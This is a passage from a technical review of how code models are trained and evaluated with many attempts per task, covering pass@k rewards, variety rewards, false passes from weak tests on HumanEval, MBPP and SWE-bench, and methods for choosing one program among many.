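*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger counterexample from programming. It introduces a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by coloured patterns. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in one family with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. After the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps,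 and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

This disproves any general claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the original model. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' measurements, which concern models trained with ordinary rewards on mixed collections of problems. Sun and colleagues also found that easier tasks or weaker training setups mainly sharpened existing skills.

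### Rewarding the group's success

If the goal is pass@k, the training can reward a whole group of programs for containing at least one success. The difficulty is deciding how much credit each program deserves. The *leave-one-out credit* compares the group's score with the score it would have had without that program:

- If one of four programs passes, the group scores 1, and without that program it would score 0. The passing program gets a credit of 1 and the others get 0.
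- If two pass, removing either one still leaves a success, so all four get 0.
- If none passes, all four again get 0.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, generate n programs per task and average this credit over every possible group of k. A passing program earns credit only in groups where all the other members fail. If c of the n programs pass, its average credit is therefore

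C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The next table applies this formula to 16 programs, the number they used in their experiments.

| Programs that pass, out of 16 | Credit for each, k = 1 | Credit for each, k = 4 | Credit for each, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1, every success counts equally, as in ordinary training on correctness. At larger k, rare successes count for much more, and a task that the model already solves reliably has almost no influence. The credit doesn't depend on whether the programs differ from one another, so two identical correct programs receive as much as two different ones. It preserves variety only indirectly, because training no longer reinforces a program once successes are common.

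Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on MBPP and tested them on HumanEval.

| Model | k used in training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1 | 37.7% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 8 | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 67.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8 | 63.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 79.3% |

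Training for k = 8 raised pass@16 by 10.9 and 6.5 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.0 and 3.8 points. Walder and Karkhanis also tried starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps. That model had a higher pass@k than the ordinary one at every k above 1, with no loss of pass@1. Their HumanEval results don't include this schedule, so there is little evidence that it avoids the trade-off in programming.

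Group rewards cannot help if no program ever succeeds. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Training on pass@k solved no more of these problems than ordinary training and lowered pass@1, and larger values of k did worse. They also point out that some forms of the method give failing answers part of the reward, which weakens the signal from the rare correct one. Walder and Karkhanis got large gains on a set of visual puzzles where ordinary training stalled, but there the model found some correct answers even in ordinary training, so the group reward had successes to amplify.

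The credit is never negative, so it pushes the model toward some programs without pushing it away from any. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) makes the credit less noisy by subtracting from each program's credit the average credit that the other programs would have earned without it in the group. On five mathematics benchmarks, this improved average pass@256 by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another, compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method.

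### Penalising near-duplicates directly

Le Bronnec and colleagues measured how these kinds of training affect the variety of programs, and then tried rewarding variety directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on short problems from MBPP and contest problems from Code-Contest and TACO. They then drew 200 programs for each of 915 test tasks. With three models, this gave 2,745 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version on the same task.

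Their measure of variety is 1 minus the average JPlag similarity over all pairs of programs for a task. It is 0 if JPlag scores every pair as identical. The next table shows the average change from the *untrained* model, in percentage points for the pass rates.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | JPlag variety | Comparisons where variety rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 | −0.046 | 36% |
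| Group success, groups of 10 | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 | +0.123 | 67% |
| Walder and Karkhanis's method | +7.2 | +14.9 | +15.5 | +0.083 | 60% |
| Correctness plus a variety reward | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 | +0.298 | 77% |

Training on correctness alone reduced variety in 57% of comparisons, though the average change was small. The training still raised pass@100 by 10.6 points, so the untrained models had not overtaken the trained ones by k = 100. Yue and colleagues, who used other models and training data, found that untrained models overtook trained ones at k in the tens or hundreds.

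The variety reward in the last row is calculated like the leave-one-out credit, but from the similarity between programs. Suppose a group has three programs, two of them 0.95 similar to each other and each 0.30 similar to the third. The average similarity is 0.52, and the variety is 1 minus that, or 0.48. Without either one of the near-duplicates, the variety would be 0.70, so each of them gets a credit of −0.22. Without the third program, it would be 0.05, so the third gets +0.43. Training adds this credit, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the credit for passing the tests.

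Comparing the two more elaborate methods with *training on correctness alone* tests them more fairly. The table below gives the differences in percentage points.

| Tasks | Model | Variety reward: pass@1 | Variety reward: pass@100 | Walder and Karkhanis's method: pass@1 | Walder and Karkhanis's method: pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Qwen3-4B | +20.8 | +12.5 | +0.1 | +5.4 |
| MBPP | Qwen3-8B | +10.9 | +8.4 | +0.2 | +8.2 |
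| MBPP | Olmo3-7B | +6.8 | +6.3 | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| Code-Contest | Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +6.6 | −3.4 | +6.4 |
| Code-Contest | Qwen3-8B | +2.9 | +2.1 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Code-Contest | Olmo3-7B | −0.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.8 |
| TACO | Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +11.3 | −4.5 | +7.1 |
| TACO | Qwen3-8B | +1.1 | +10.2 | −3.7 | +6.2 |
| TACO | Olmo3-7B | −0.3 | +0.9 | −6.6 | +1.3 |

Walder and Karkhanis's method kept pass@1 steady on the short MBPP problems but lowered it by 2.4 to 6.6 points on every contest set. The variety reward never lowered pass@1 by more than 0.3 points, but its benefits were uneven. It gave Olmo3-7B almost no gain on the contest problems, where Walder and Karkhanis's method reached a higher pass@100.

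The variety reward also made the correct programs more varied. On TACO, Le Bronnec and colleagues grouped Qwen3-8B's correct programs by similarity. The spread was equivalent to 1.7 equally large groups after training on correctness alone, and to 8.3 with the variety reward. Rewarding variety without correctness made the programs very different from one another, but nearly all were wrong. Raising the temperature helped less than the variety reward. For Qwen3-4B on MBPP, raising it from 1 to 2 after training on correctness increased pass@100 from 90.0% to 92.4%, while the model trained with the variety reward reached 99.3% at temperature 1.

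The comparison slightly favours the variety reward, because Le Bronnec and colleagues chose its weight separately for each set of tasks by validation scores but fixed k at 10 for the group methods. The variety reward's results on MBPP also varied a lot between training runs. Over five runs with Qwen3-4B, pass@1 averaged 89.8% with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 72.3% and 1.6 points when only correctness was rewarded. On TACO, the same model's pass@1 was 26.5% with the variety reward and 25.2% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, but its pass@10 was clearly higher, 46.7% compared with 40.8%.

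It is unclear why rewarding variety raises pass@1 by as much as 20 points on MBPP. More varied groups may solve more of the training tasks, so the model learns from more of them. They may also be more likely to include a wrong program that passes the tests, which training then reinforces. Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that weak tests can reward such programs, and they did not rescore their models with stricter tests.

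## Experiments with tests that miss errors

The benchmark scores above include some false passes, and each extra candidate gives a model another chance to produce one. Weak tests therefore inflate pass@k more than pass@1.

### How false passes add up

For one task, let t be the probability that a candidate is correct and f the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. If the tests accept every correct program, a candidate passes with probability t + f, and the formula for a single task gives

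reported pass@k = 1 − (1 − t − f)^k

Counting only correct candidates gives the true score, 1 − (1 − t)^k. The table compares the true and measured scores for three invented tasks, all with f = 0.02.

| Task | Pass@1, reported | Pass@1, true | Pass@10, reported | Pass@10, true | Pass@100, reported | Pass@100, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (t = 0.5) | 52% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
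| Hard (t = 0.01) | 3% | 1% | 26% | 10% | 95% | 63% |
| Impossible (t = 0) | 2% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Average | 19% | 17% | 48% | 36% | 94% | 54% |

The error in the average grows from 2 points at k = 1 to 40 points at k = 100. All of this growth comes from the tasks that the model rarely or never solves. The easy task adds none, because a correct candidate almost always turns up alongside any wrong one that passes the tests.

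On any one task, the first candidate to pass is correct with probability t/(t + f), no matter which try it comes on. Across a benchmark, though, the tasks with no pass after many tries are mostly hard ones, where a larger share of passes are false. In this example, the first passing candidate is correct 89% of the time if it comes on try 1, 21% on try 10, and 12% on try 100.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar result for mathematics answers that developers collect as training data. If a model answers correctly with probability α, and a share ε of its wrong answers pass the check, then a passing answer is wrong with probability (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε). With ε = 5%, this probability is 5% for a problem with α = 0.5 and 83% for one with α = 0.01. It does not depend on the number of samples, but a large budget does harm because it lets more answers to very hard problems into the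 collection.

Someone who needs a single program faces a further loss. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a program picked at random from those that pass is correct:

t/(t + f) × [1 − (1 − t − f)^k]

For the hard task at k = 100, the chance of getting a correct program by picking at random from the candidates that pass the tests is 32%, although the reported score is 95% and a correct program is among the candidates 63% of the time. More candidates can never raise this chance above t/(t + f), or 33%, where t is the probability that a candidate is correct and f is the probability that it is wrong but passes. Weak tests reduce accuracy much less when there are few candidates. Iyengar proves that the loss compared with perfect tests is at most k times the share of wrong programs that pass. If one wrong program in a thousand passes, the loss with ten candidates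 is at most one percentage point.

### Filtering with weak tests and checking with strong ones

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this loss on real programs. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the filter and judged correctness by the larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Their models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen-6B, through the Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and Command families to GPT-4o. At temperature 0.8, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. For Command Light, a weak model that often had no passing program, they drew 1,000 per HumanEval task. After they removed tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP tasks remained.

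One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For another task, Code Llama 7B wrote a program that sorted number words such as "three" and "one" correctly but dropped repeats.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited tries. This limit is the probability that a program is correct given that it passes the original tests, averaged over tasks. Models with lower single-try accuracy also had lower limits, and the relationship was close to linear on both benchmarks. A weak model cannot match a stronger one by resampling if its limit is below the stronger model's single-try accuracy. This was true of many of the weaker models compared with GPT-4o.

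Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The link between a model's ability and its ceiling was stronger on these tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues assume that the extended tests catch every wrong program, so any errors those tests miss would make the true ceilings lower. They also assume that the original tests never reject a correct program. When a model had no passing program for a task, they could only calculate the best and worst cases for its ceiling on that task. People wrote the tests that served as the filter, and a developer with a new task often has no such tests.

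### When a false pass has a cost

A wrong program that looks correct can be worse than no program, because someone may use it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each HumanEval task a reward of 1 if the first passing program was correct and 0 if nothing passed within k tries. If the first passing program was wrong, they subtracted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They repeated this for 1,000 random orderings of each model's 200 programs.

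Even though the experiment treated computation as free, the best k was often below 10. At a cost of 4, it was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At a high enough cost the best k was zero, so a user would do better not to ask the model. The false-pass rate rose steeply with k for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, which therefore had a much higher best k at low costs. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

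They also built a simple model with two kinds of task, which shows why the best k is so low. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimated that 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a rate of 0.13. The tests reject 75% of wrong programs. The table below uses these values to show how often the search ends on each try.

| Try | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a false pass |
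|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, a third try does more harm than good, so the best k is 2. If a false pass is twice as harmful, the second try also does more harm than good, and the best k is 1. If it is ten times as harmful, even the first try does more harm than good. A search with no limit on the number of tries would end with a correct program on 72% of tasks and a false pass on the other 28%, while the reported pass@k would approach 100%.

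### Evidence from newer models

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found that, across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of *wrong programs that pass* rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that the share of *passing programs that are wrong* falls with ability, because a strong model writes few wrong programs, although the ones it does write are harder to catch. If the weak model were correct on 1% of its attempts at a task and the strong one on 80%, then at the two measured rates 60% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 7% of the strong model's.

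Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, came closer to repeating the experiment on newer models. They gave small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 family of open models, eight tries per task. They kept the programs that passed the tests a user could see, submitted the one with the highest average log probability, and scored it on held-out tests. The largest version got one try per task.

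| Model | Tries | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 74.2% | 87.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 77.8% | 89.4% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| 32 billion | 1 | 77.9% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 56.6% |

With eight tries, the 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat a model more than four times its size. This is consistent with the limit described by Stroebl and colleagues, which applies only when the stronger model's single-try accuracy is higher than the weaker model can reach with retries. Here the gap was small enough for retries to close. The 3-billion-parameter model fell short on two of the four benchmarks.

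Galanti and colleagues also tested a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-27B, after compressing it to about one bit per parameter. With two to four tries, the compressed model matched the uncompressed model's single-try accuracy on all four benchmarks. The experiments did not penalize false passes, and the system submitted a program even when none passed the visible tests. The results therefore don't show whether the best k is still low for newer models when wrong programs do harm.

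### Wrong repairs that pass on SWE-bench

False passes also affect benchmarks built from real software projects. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks, then ran them on the agents' accepted changes and on the project's own fix. Two of the researchers reviewed by hand every case where the results differed. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs at once, so a change that crashed when only one input had a gap still passed.

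"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" reports 345 wrong code changes that SWE-bench had accepted, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. Weak tests were one cause. The program that reads the test logs had also misread many of them, and fixing it exposed 64 wrong changes on Lite and 79 on Verified.

The corrections changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified, mostly by small amounts. On Verified, the leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up fell from 54.2% to the same score. The only changes in the top 16 on Lite were three swaps between neighbours. The method could not check tasks that no agent had solved, and it relied on one model to write the tests.

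In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for lines of code that the existing tests did not reach. They then had a model write plausible but wrong repairs that passed, and added tests to catch those. They ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted changes from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The UTBoost tests rejected 105 of these changes, or 1%, and the new tests rejected 2,184, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

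Some of these rejections may be too strict. A manual check found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the project's own fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected those tests, but leaving out the 53 tasks instead gives a share of rejected changes of 15%. In one of their examples, 25 changes failed because they could not handle a database password stored as a number, a case that is missing from their summary of the task's description.

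Two earlier estimates, collected in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), lie in between. In one, 12.75% of 251 changes from an agent using GPT-4 passed the tests but were wrong. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing changes from three systems were wrong. The estimates differ partly because the researchers checked different agents and some looked harder for errors.

These figures all come from agents that submitted one change per task, so they measure errors in pass@1. The error is probably larger in scores based on hundreds of attempts, such as those Brown and colleagues reported on SWE-bench Lite.

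### More tests, or more than one pass

The direct remedy is better tests, but when k is large they must miss very few errors. Cutting f, the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, from 0.02 to 0.002 would lower an impossible task's reported pass@100 from 87% to 18%. To bring it below 1%, f would have to be about 0.0001.

Models can now write some of these tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), several models made 1,964 attempts at 41 recent programming-contest problems, and 596 of the programs passed the public examples. A coding agent then wrote tests to find the wrong programs among those 596. Its tests caught more of them than any of five other sets of tests did, whether each set was limited to 1 input, 60 inputs or any number in between. AlphaCode's developers had also added generated tests to their contest problems.

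More tests help much less if they share the candidates' mistakes. *Verification Trap* (2026) covers tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise. A model that accepts the premise writes tests that confirm it. The experiment used 64 candidates per task and varied how many tests the model wrote to choose between them. On MBPP, even the largest number of tests only modestly reduced the cases in which the model chose a wrong candidate despite having a correct one.

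Another remedy is to require more than one candidate to pass. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, define a score that counts a task as solved only if at least m of its k candidates pass. Setting m = 1 gives pass@k, and m = k gives pass^k. They introduced the score to measure reliability rather than to remove false passes. They tested a model they had trained further to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Its scores with ten candidates fell sharply as m rose from 2 to 5 to 10, so most of its candidates failed on tasks that pass@10 counted as solved.

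The rule does reduce the effect of false passes when they are rare. For the impossible task with f = 0.02 and 100 candidates, the chance of counting it as solved falls from 87% at m = 1 to 60% at m = 2 and 5% at m = 5. A task on which 20% of candidates pass is still counted as solved 99.8% of the time at m = 10.

However, the rule depends only on how many candidates pass, not on why. If the model really solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that the task counts as solved also drops to 5% at m = 5, so the rule would lose many of the rare successes that make large k useful. If 30% of candidates make the same mistake and the tests miss it, requiring 5 passes in 100 has almost no effect. Requiring several passes can therefore make a benchmark score more cautious, but it can't replace better tests.

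### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs each. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions crashed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

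Wrong rejections matter less as k grows, while false passes matter more, so the two errors don't cancel out. Suppose the tests accept only half of a model's correct programs and no wrong ones. For a task with t = 0.3, this halves pass@1 from 30% to 15%, but it lowers pass@10 only from 97% to 80% and leaves pass@100 near 100%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) makes the same distinction between wrong rejections and false passes, after an audit of a new benchmark's tests found 24 defects that rejected correct work and only 2 that accepted wrong work.

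More candidates do not help if the tests reject every reasonable solution. A model can then pass only by guessing or remembering a requirement that is missing from the task description. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning contained details from the project's release notes, including a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

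The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, leaving only about 15 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed most of the flawed ones. Its score probably reflects some familiarity with the published fixes as well as programming skill.

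## Experiments on choosing one program out of many

A user who wants one working program from k candidates needs a selector to choose it. The selector's score is the share of tasks on which the program it submits is correct, and the *selection gap* is pass@k minus that score. In the invented benchmark of five tasks, pass@1 was 0.40 and pass@4 was 0.80. A selector that submitted a correct program on three of the tasks would score 0.60, leaving a gap of 0.20 from pass@4.

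Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measure how much of the possible gain a selector recovers:

share recovered = (selector's score − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

The share recovered is 0 on average for a random pick, 1 for a perfect selector, and one half for the selector in the example. It is negative if the selector does worse than a random pick. Choosing by token probability, as in the Codex paper, recovered about a sixth.

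Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, at least one of the eight solved 79.0%, and the attempts their selector chose solved 76.4%. The selector gained 9.4 of the 12.0 points that perfect selection would have added, or 78%. Most of the system's failures were tasks with no correct attempt to choose. The selector missed a correct attempt on only 2.6% of tasks, so a better selector could add at most 2.6 points. The 78% is approximate because the 67.0% comes from a separate single run. It would be 81% if the true single-attempt average were 65%, and 74% if it were 69%.

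### One submission from several attempts

The 76.4% is the score of the whole system, so it is not GPT-5.4 nano's pass@1. It is also not a pass@8, because the system chose a program without using the hidden tests.

In 2025, Anthropic published scores for several Claude models both with ordinary attempts and with one attempt chosen from several. In September, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified with ordinary attempts and 82.0% with a "high compute" setup. In that setup, the model made several attempts in parallel, the system discarded changes that broke the project's visible tests, and a scoring model chose one of the rest. In February, a similar procedure had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 63.7% to 70.3% on the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's systems.

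Without a pass@k for the same attempts, these figures don't show how close the scoring model came to a perfect choice.

### AlphaCode: ten submissions from a million candidates

AlphaCode's developers allowed their system ten submissions per contest problem, to mimic the penalty contestants receive for wrong submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports 10@k, the share of problems solved when the system generates k candidate programs and submits at most ten of them. Pass@k is the special case in which it submits all k.

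The developers generated up to a million candidates per problem. To keep them varied, they requested half in Python and half in C++, and added random topic tags and difficulty ratings to the requests. The system then ran every candidate on the example tests in the problem description, which eliminated more than 99% of them. On about a tenth of the problems, no candidate passed. Finally, the system grouped the remaining programs by behaviour and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest.

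The next table shows what the grouping added for a version with one billion parameters, on 117 validation problems.

| Candidates per problem | 10@k, example tests only | 10@k, example tests and grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% |

Grouping helped only when there were many candidates. If fewer than 1% of 1,000 candidates pass the example tests, about ten or fewer remain on average, and the system can often submit them all. With a million candidates, thousands remain, and many of them are equivalent. Without filtering by the example tests, submitting ten random candidates solved about the same share of problems no matter how many the model wrote. Even with both filtering and grouping, the solve rate stayed well below pass@k.

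The developers also checked the hidden tests that decide these scores. For each of 50 problems, they examined by hand one of the model's programs that the tests had accepted. With the original tests, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. The developers then altered existing test inputs to make new ones, keeping an altered input only if 30 known correct solutions agreed on the output, and dropped problems whose tests were still too weak. After these changes, 4% of the accepted programs (2 in 50) were wrong, although 46% were either wrong or too slow.

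This improvement is in the benchmark, not the selector. On a new problem, a selector has no known correct solutions to check outputs against, so AlphaCode's selector uses its generated inputs only to find programs that produce the same outputs.

### CodeT: agreement between programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, tried to select a program without any trusted tests. They deleted the examples from the problem descriptions and had one model write both the programs and the tests:

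1. The model writes 100 programs for the problem.
2. The model receives the description again, with an instruction to check the function's correctness, and writes up to 500 tests. Each test consists of an input and an expected output, and either may be a mistake.
3. The software runs every program on every test.
4. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.
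6. The software submits a program from the group with the highest score.

Their small example is a function that squares a number, with three programs and five tests. The programs and tests below are invented to match their counts.

| Test | x × x | x to the power 2 | x + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gives 9 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 gives 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0 gives 0 | pass | pass | pass |
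| 3 gives 6 (wrong test) | fail | fail | pass |
| 1 gives 2 (wrong test) | fail | fail | pass |

The first two programs form a group that scores 2 × 3 = 6, and the doubling program scores 1 × 4 = 4. Counting tests alone would have selected the doubling program. In the experiments, the researchers used the square root of the number of programs instead of the number itself, to give the tests more weight. The scores here would be 4.2 and 4.

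The table shows results for two later Codex models. The single program came from temperature 0 and the 100 candidates from temperature 0.8.

| Model | Benchmark | Single program | CodeT's choice | Pass@100 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | HumanEval | 33.5% | 44.5% | 77.4% | 25% |
| code-davinci-002 | HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| code-cushman-001 | MBPP | 45.9% | 55.4% | 79.9% | 28% |
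| code-davinci-002 | MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 36% |

The number of programs and the number of tests in a group both contributed to accuracy. Ranking the groups only by the number of programs gave code-cushman-001 41.2% on HumanEval. Ranking them only by the number of tests gave 29.9%, which is worse than submitting a single program.

Voting can still select a wrong program when several candidates make the same mistake. For code-cushman-001, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program among the candidates but not in the top group. One of these problems asks for the sum of the "first index value, last index value" of a list, meaning only those two numbers. Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, while three correct ones passed 158. Each group's score was its number of tests passed times the square root of its number of programs, so the wrong group won by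 276 to 274.

The quality of the tests limits CodeT's accuracy. InCoder, a weaker open model, scored 34.4% on MBPP when choosing with its own tests and 50.3% with tests from code-davinci-002. On the hard CodeContests problems, generated tests were much less useful than the trusted example given with each problem. With 1,000 candidates from code-davinci-002, CodeT alone solved 3.2%. Discarding the programs that failed the example and picking one of the rest at random solved 9.9%, and adding CodeT to this filter gave 9.6%. A perfect selector would have solved 15.2%.

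### Removing duplicates before the vote

CodeT counts each copy of a program as a vote, which can improve or worsen its choice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by standardizing the layout of code-cushman-001's programs and deleting exact copies before the vote. They did the same with the tests.

| Copies removed | HumanEval, one choice | HumanEval, ten choices | MBPP, one choice | MBPP, ten choices |
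|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 65.7% | 55.4% | 72.7% |
| Tests | 42.2% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 73.4% |
| Programs | 46.9% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 73.2% |
| Both | 42.7% | 66.4% | 54.7% | 73.2% |

Deleting copied programs helped on HumanEval and hurt slightly on MBPP. When one program is chosen, deletion changes the number of problems solved by at most about four on either benchmark, so the results don't favour deleting or keeping copies. Programs that differ only in a variable name were not deleted and still voted together, and the square root had already reduced the influence of large groups.

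### Top Pass: a ranker that reads the code

Running hundreds of tests on every candidate is not always possible. In *Top Pass*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to score a program from its code and the problem description. They trained it on 200 candidates per problem, each marked correct or incorrect by running the benchmark's tests.

An earlier ranker, CodeRanker, learned to classify each program as right or wrong, but a classifier can be accurate overall and still rank a wrong program first. Lyu and colleagues instead trained a ranker on the condition for passing pass@k, which is that the highest-ranked correct program comes before the kth wrong one. Training on that single pair per problem would give the model too little to learn from, so on CodeContests they compared the top-scoring 90% of correct programs with the top-scoring 50% of wrong ones. The training penalises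 pairs in which the correct program does not outscore the wrong one by a large enough margin. Leaving out the lowest-scoring "correct" programs also limits the harm from wrong programs that passed the tests in the training data.

| Model that wrote the programs | Random pick | CodeRanker | Top Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.2% | 7.3% | 9.7% |

The CodeContests test set has 165 problems, so Top Pass beat CodeRanker by two problems with ChatGPT and four with DeepSeek-Coder. The 9.7% is the best result among 20 combinations of the two cut-offs. The other 19 gave 7.3% to 8.5%, at most two problems more than CodeRanker. The gain over a random pick is better supported, since every combination showed it.

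### ACES: deciding which tests to trust

CodeT gives every generated test the same weight, including the wrong ones. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each test by how well it agrees with the others. They set one test aside and rank the programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass. They then pair each program that passes the set-aside test with each one that fails it, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the passing program ranks higher, counting a tie as half. This fraction, *a*, is above 0.5 if the test agrees with the rest and below 0.5 if it contradicts them.

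Suppose two correct programs pass three valid tests and fail a fourth, mistaken test, while a wrong program does the opposite. If the mistaken test is set aside, the wrong program is the only one that passes it but ranks last on the remaining tests, so a = 0. If a valid test is set aside, the correct programs pass two of the remaining tests and the wrong program passes one, so a = 1.

The simpler version, ACES-C, gives each test the weight

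max(0, a − 0.5) × s(1 − s)

where s is the share of programs that pass the test. The second factor corrects a distortion. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that, on average, a − 0.5 is proportional to d/(s(1 − s)), where d is the probability that a correct program passes the test minus the probability that a wrong one does. Multiplying by s(1 − s) leaves d, which is what a selector needs to know. A second version, ACES-O, adjusts the weights repeatedly, ranking the programs again each time.

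The proof requires the tests to favour correct programs on average. In the squaring example, two of the three tests that separate the programs are wrong, and ACES-C would give every test a weight of zero.

The researchers compared selectors on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all from GPT-3.5-Turbo. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests.

| Selector | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
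|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| Most tests passed | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| CodeT | 78.0% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
| ACES-C | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| ACES-O | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

ACES-O solved eight more HumanEval+ problems than counting passed tests did, but only two more MBPP problems than CodeT. On 52 MBPP problems, the tests favoured wrong programs over correct ones on average, or favoured neither. ACES-O still chose a correct program on 16 of these problems, and ACES-C on 9.

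Neither version of ACES was best in every experiment. On LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of problems, Sun, Zhang and colleagues used candidates from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B. Picking a candidate at random solved 20.7% of the problems. Counting passed tests solved 17.1% and ACES-O solved 19.7%, both worse than picking at random, while ACES-C solved 25.0%. A user with new problems would not know in advance which version to use.

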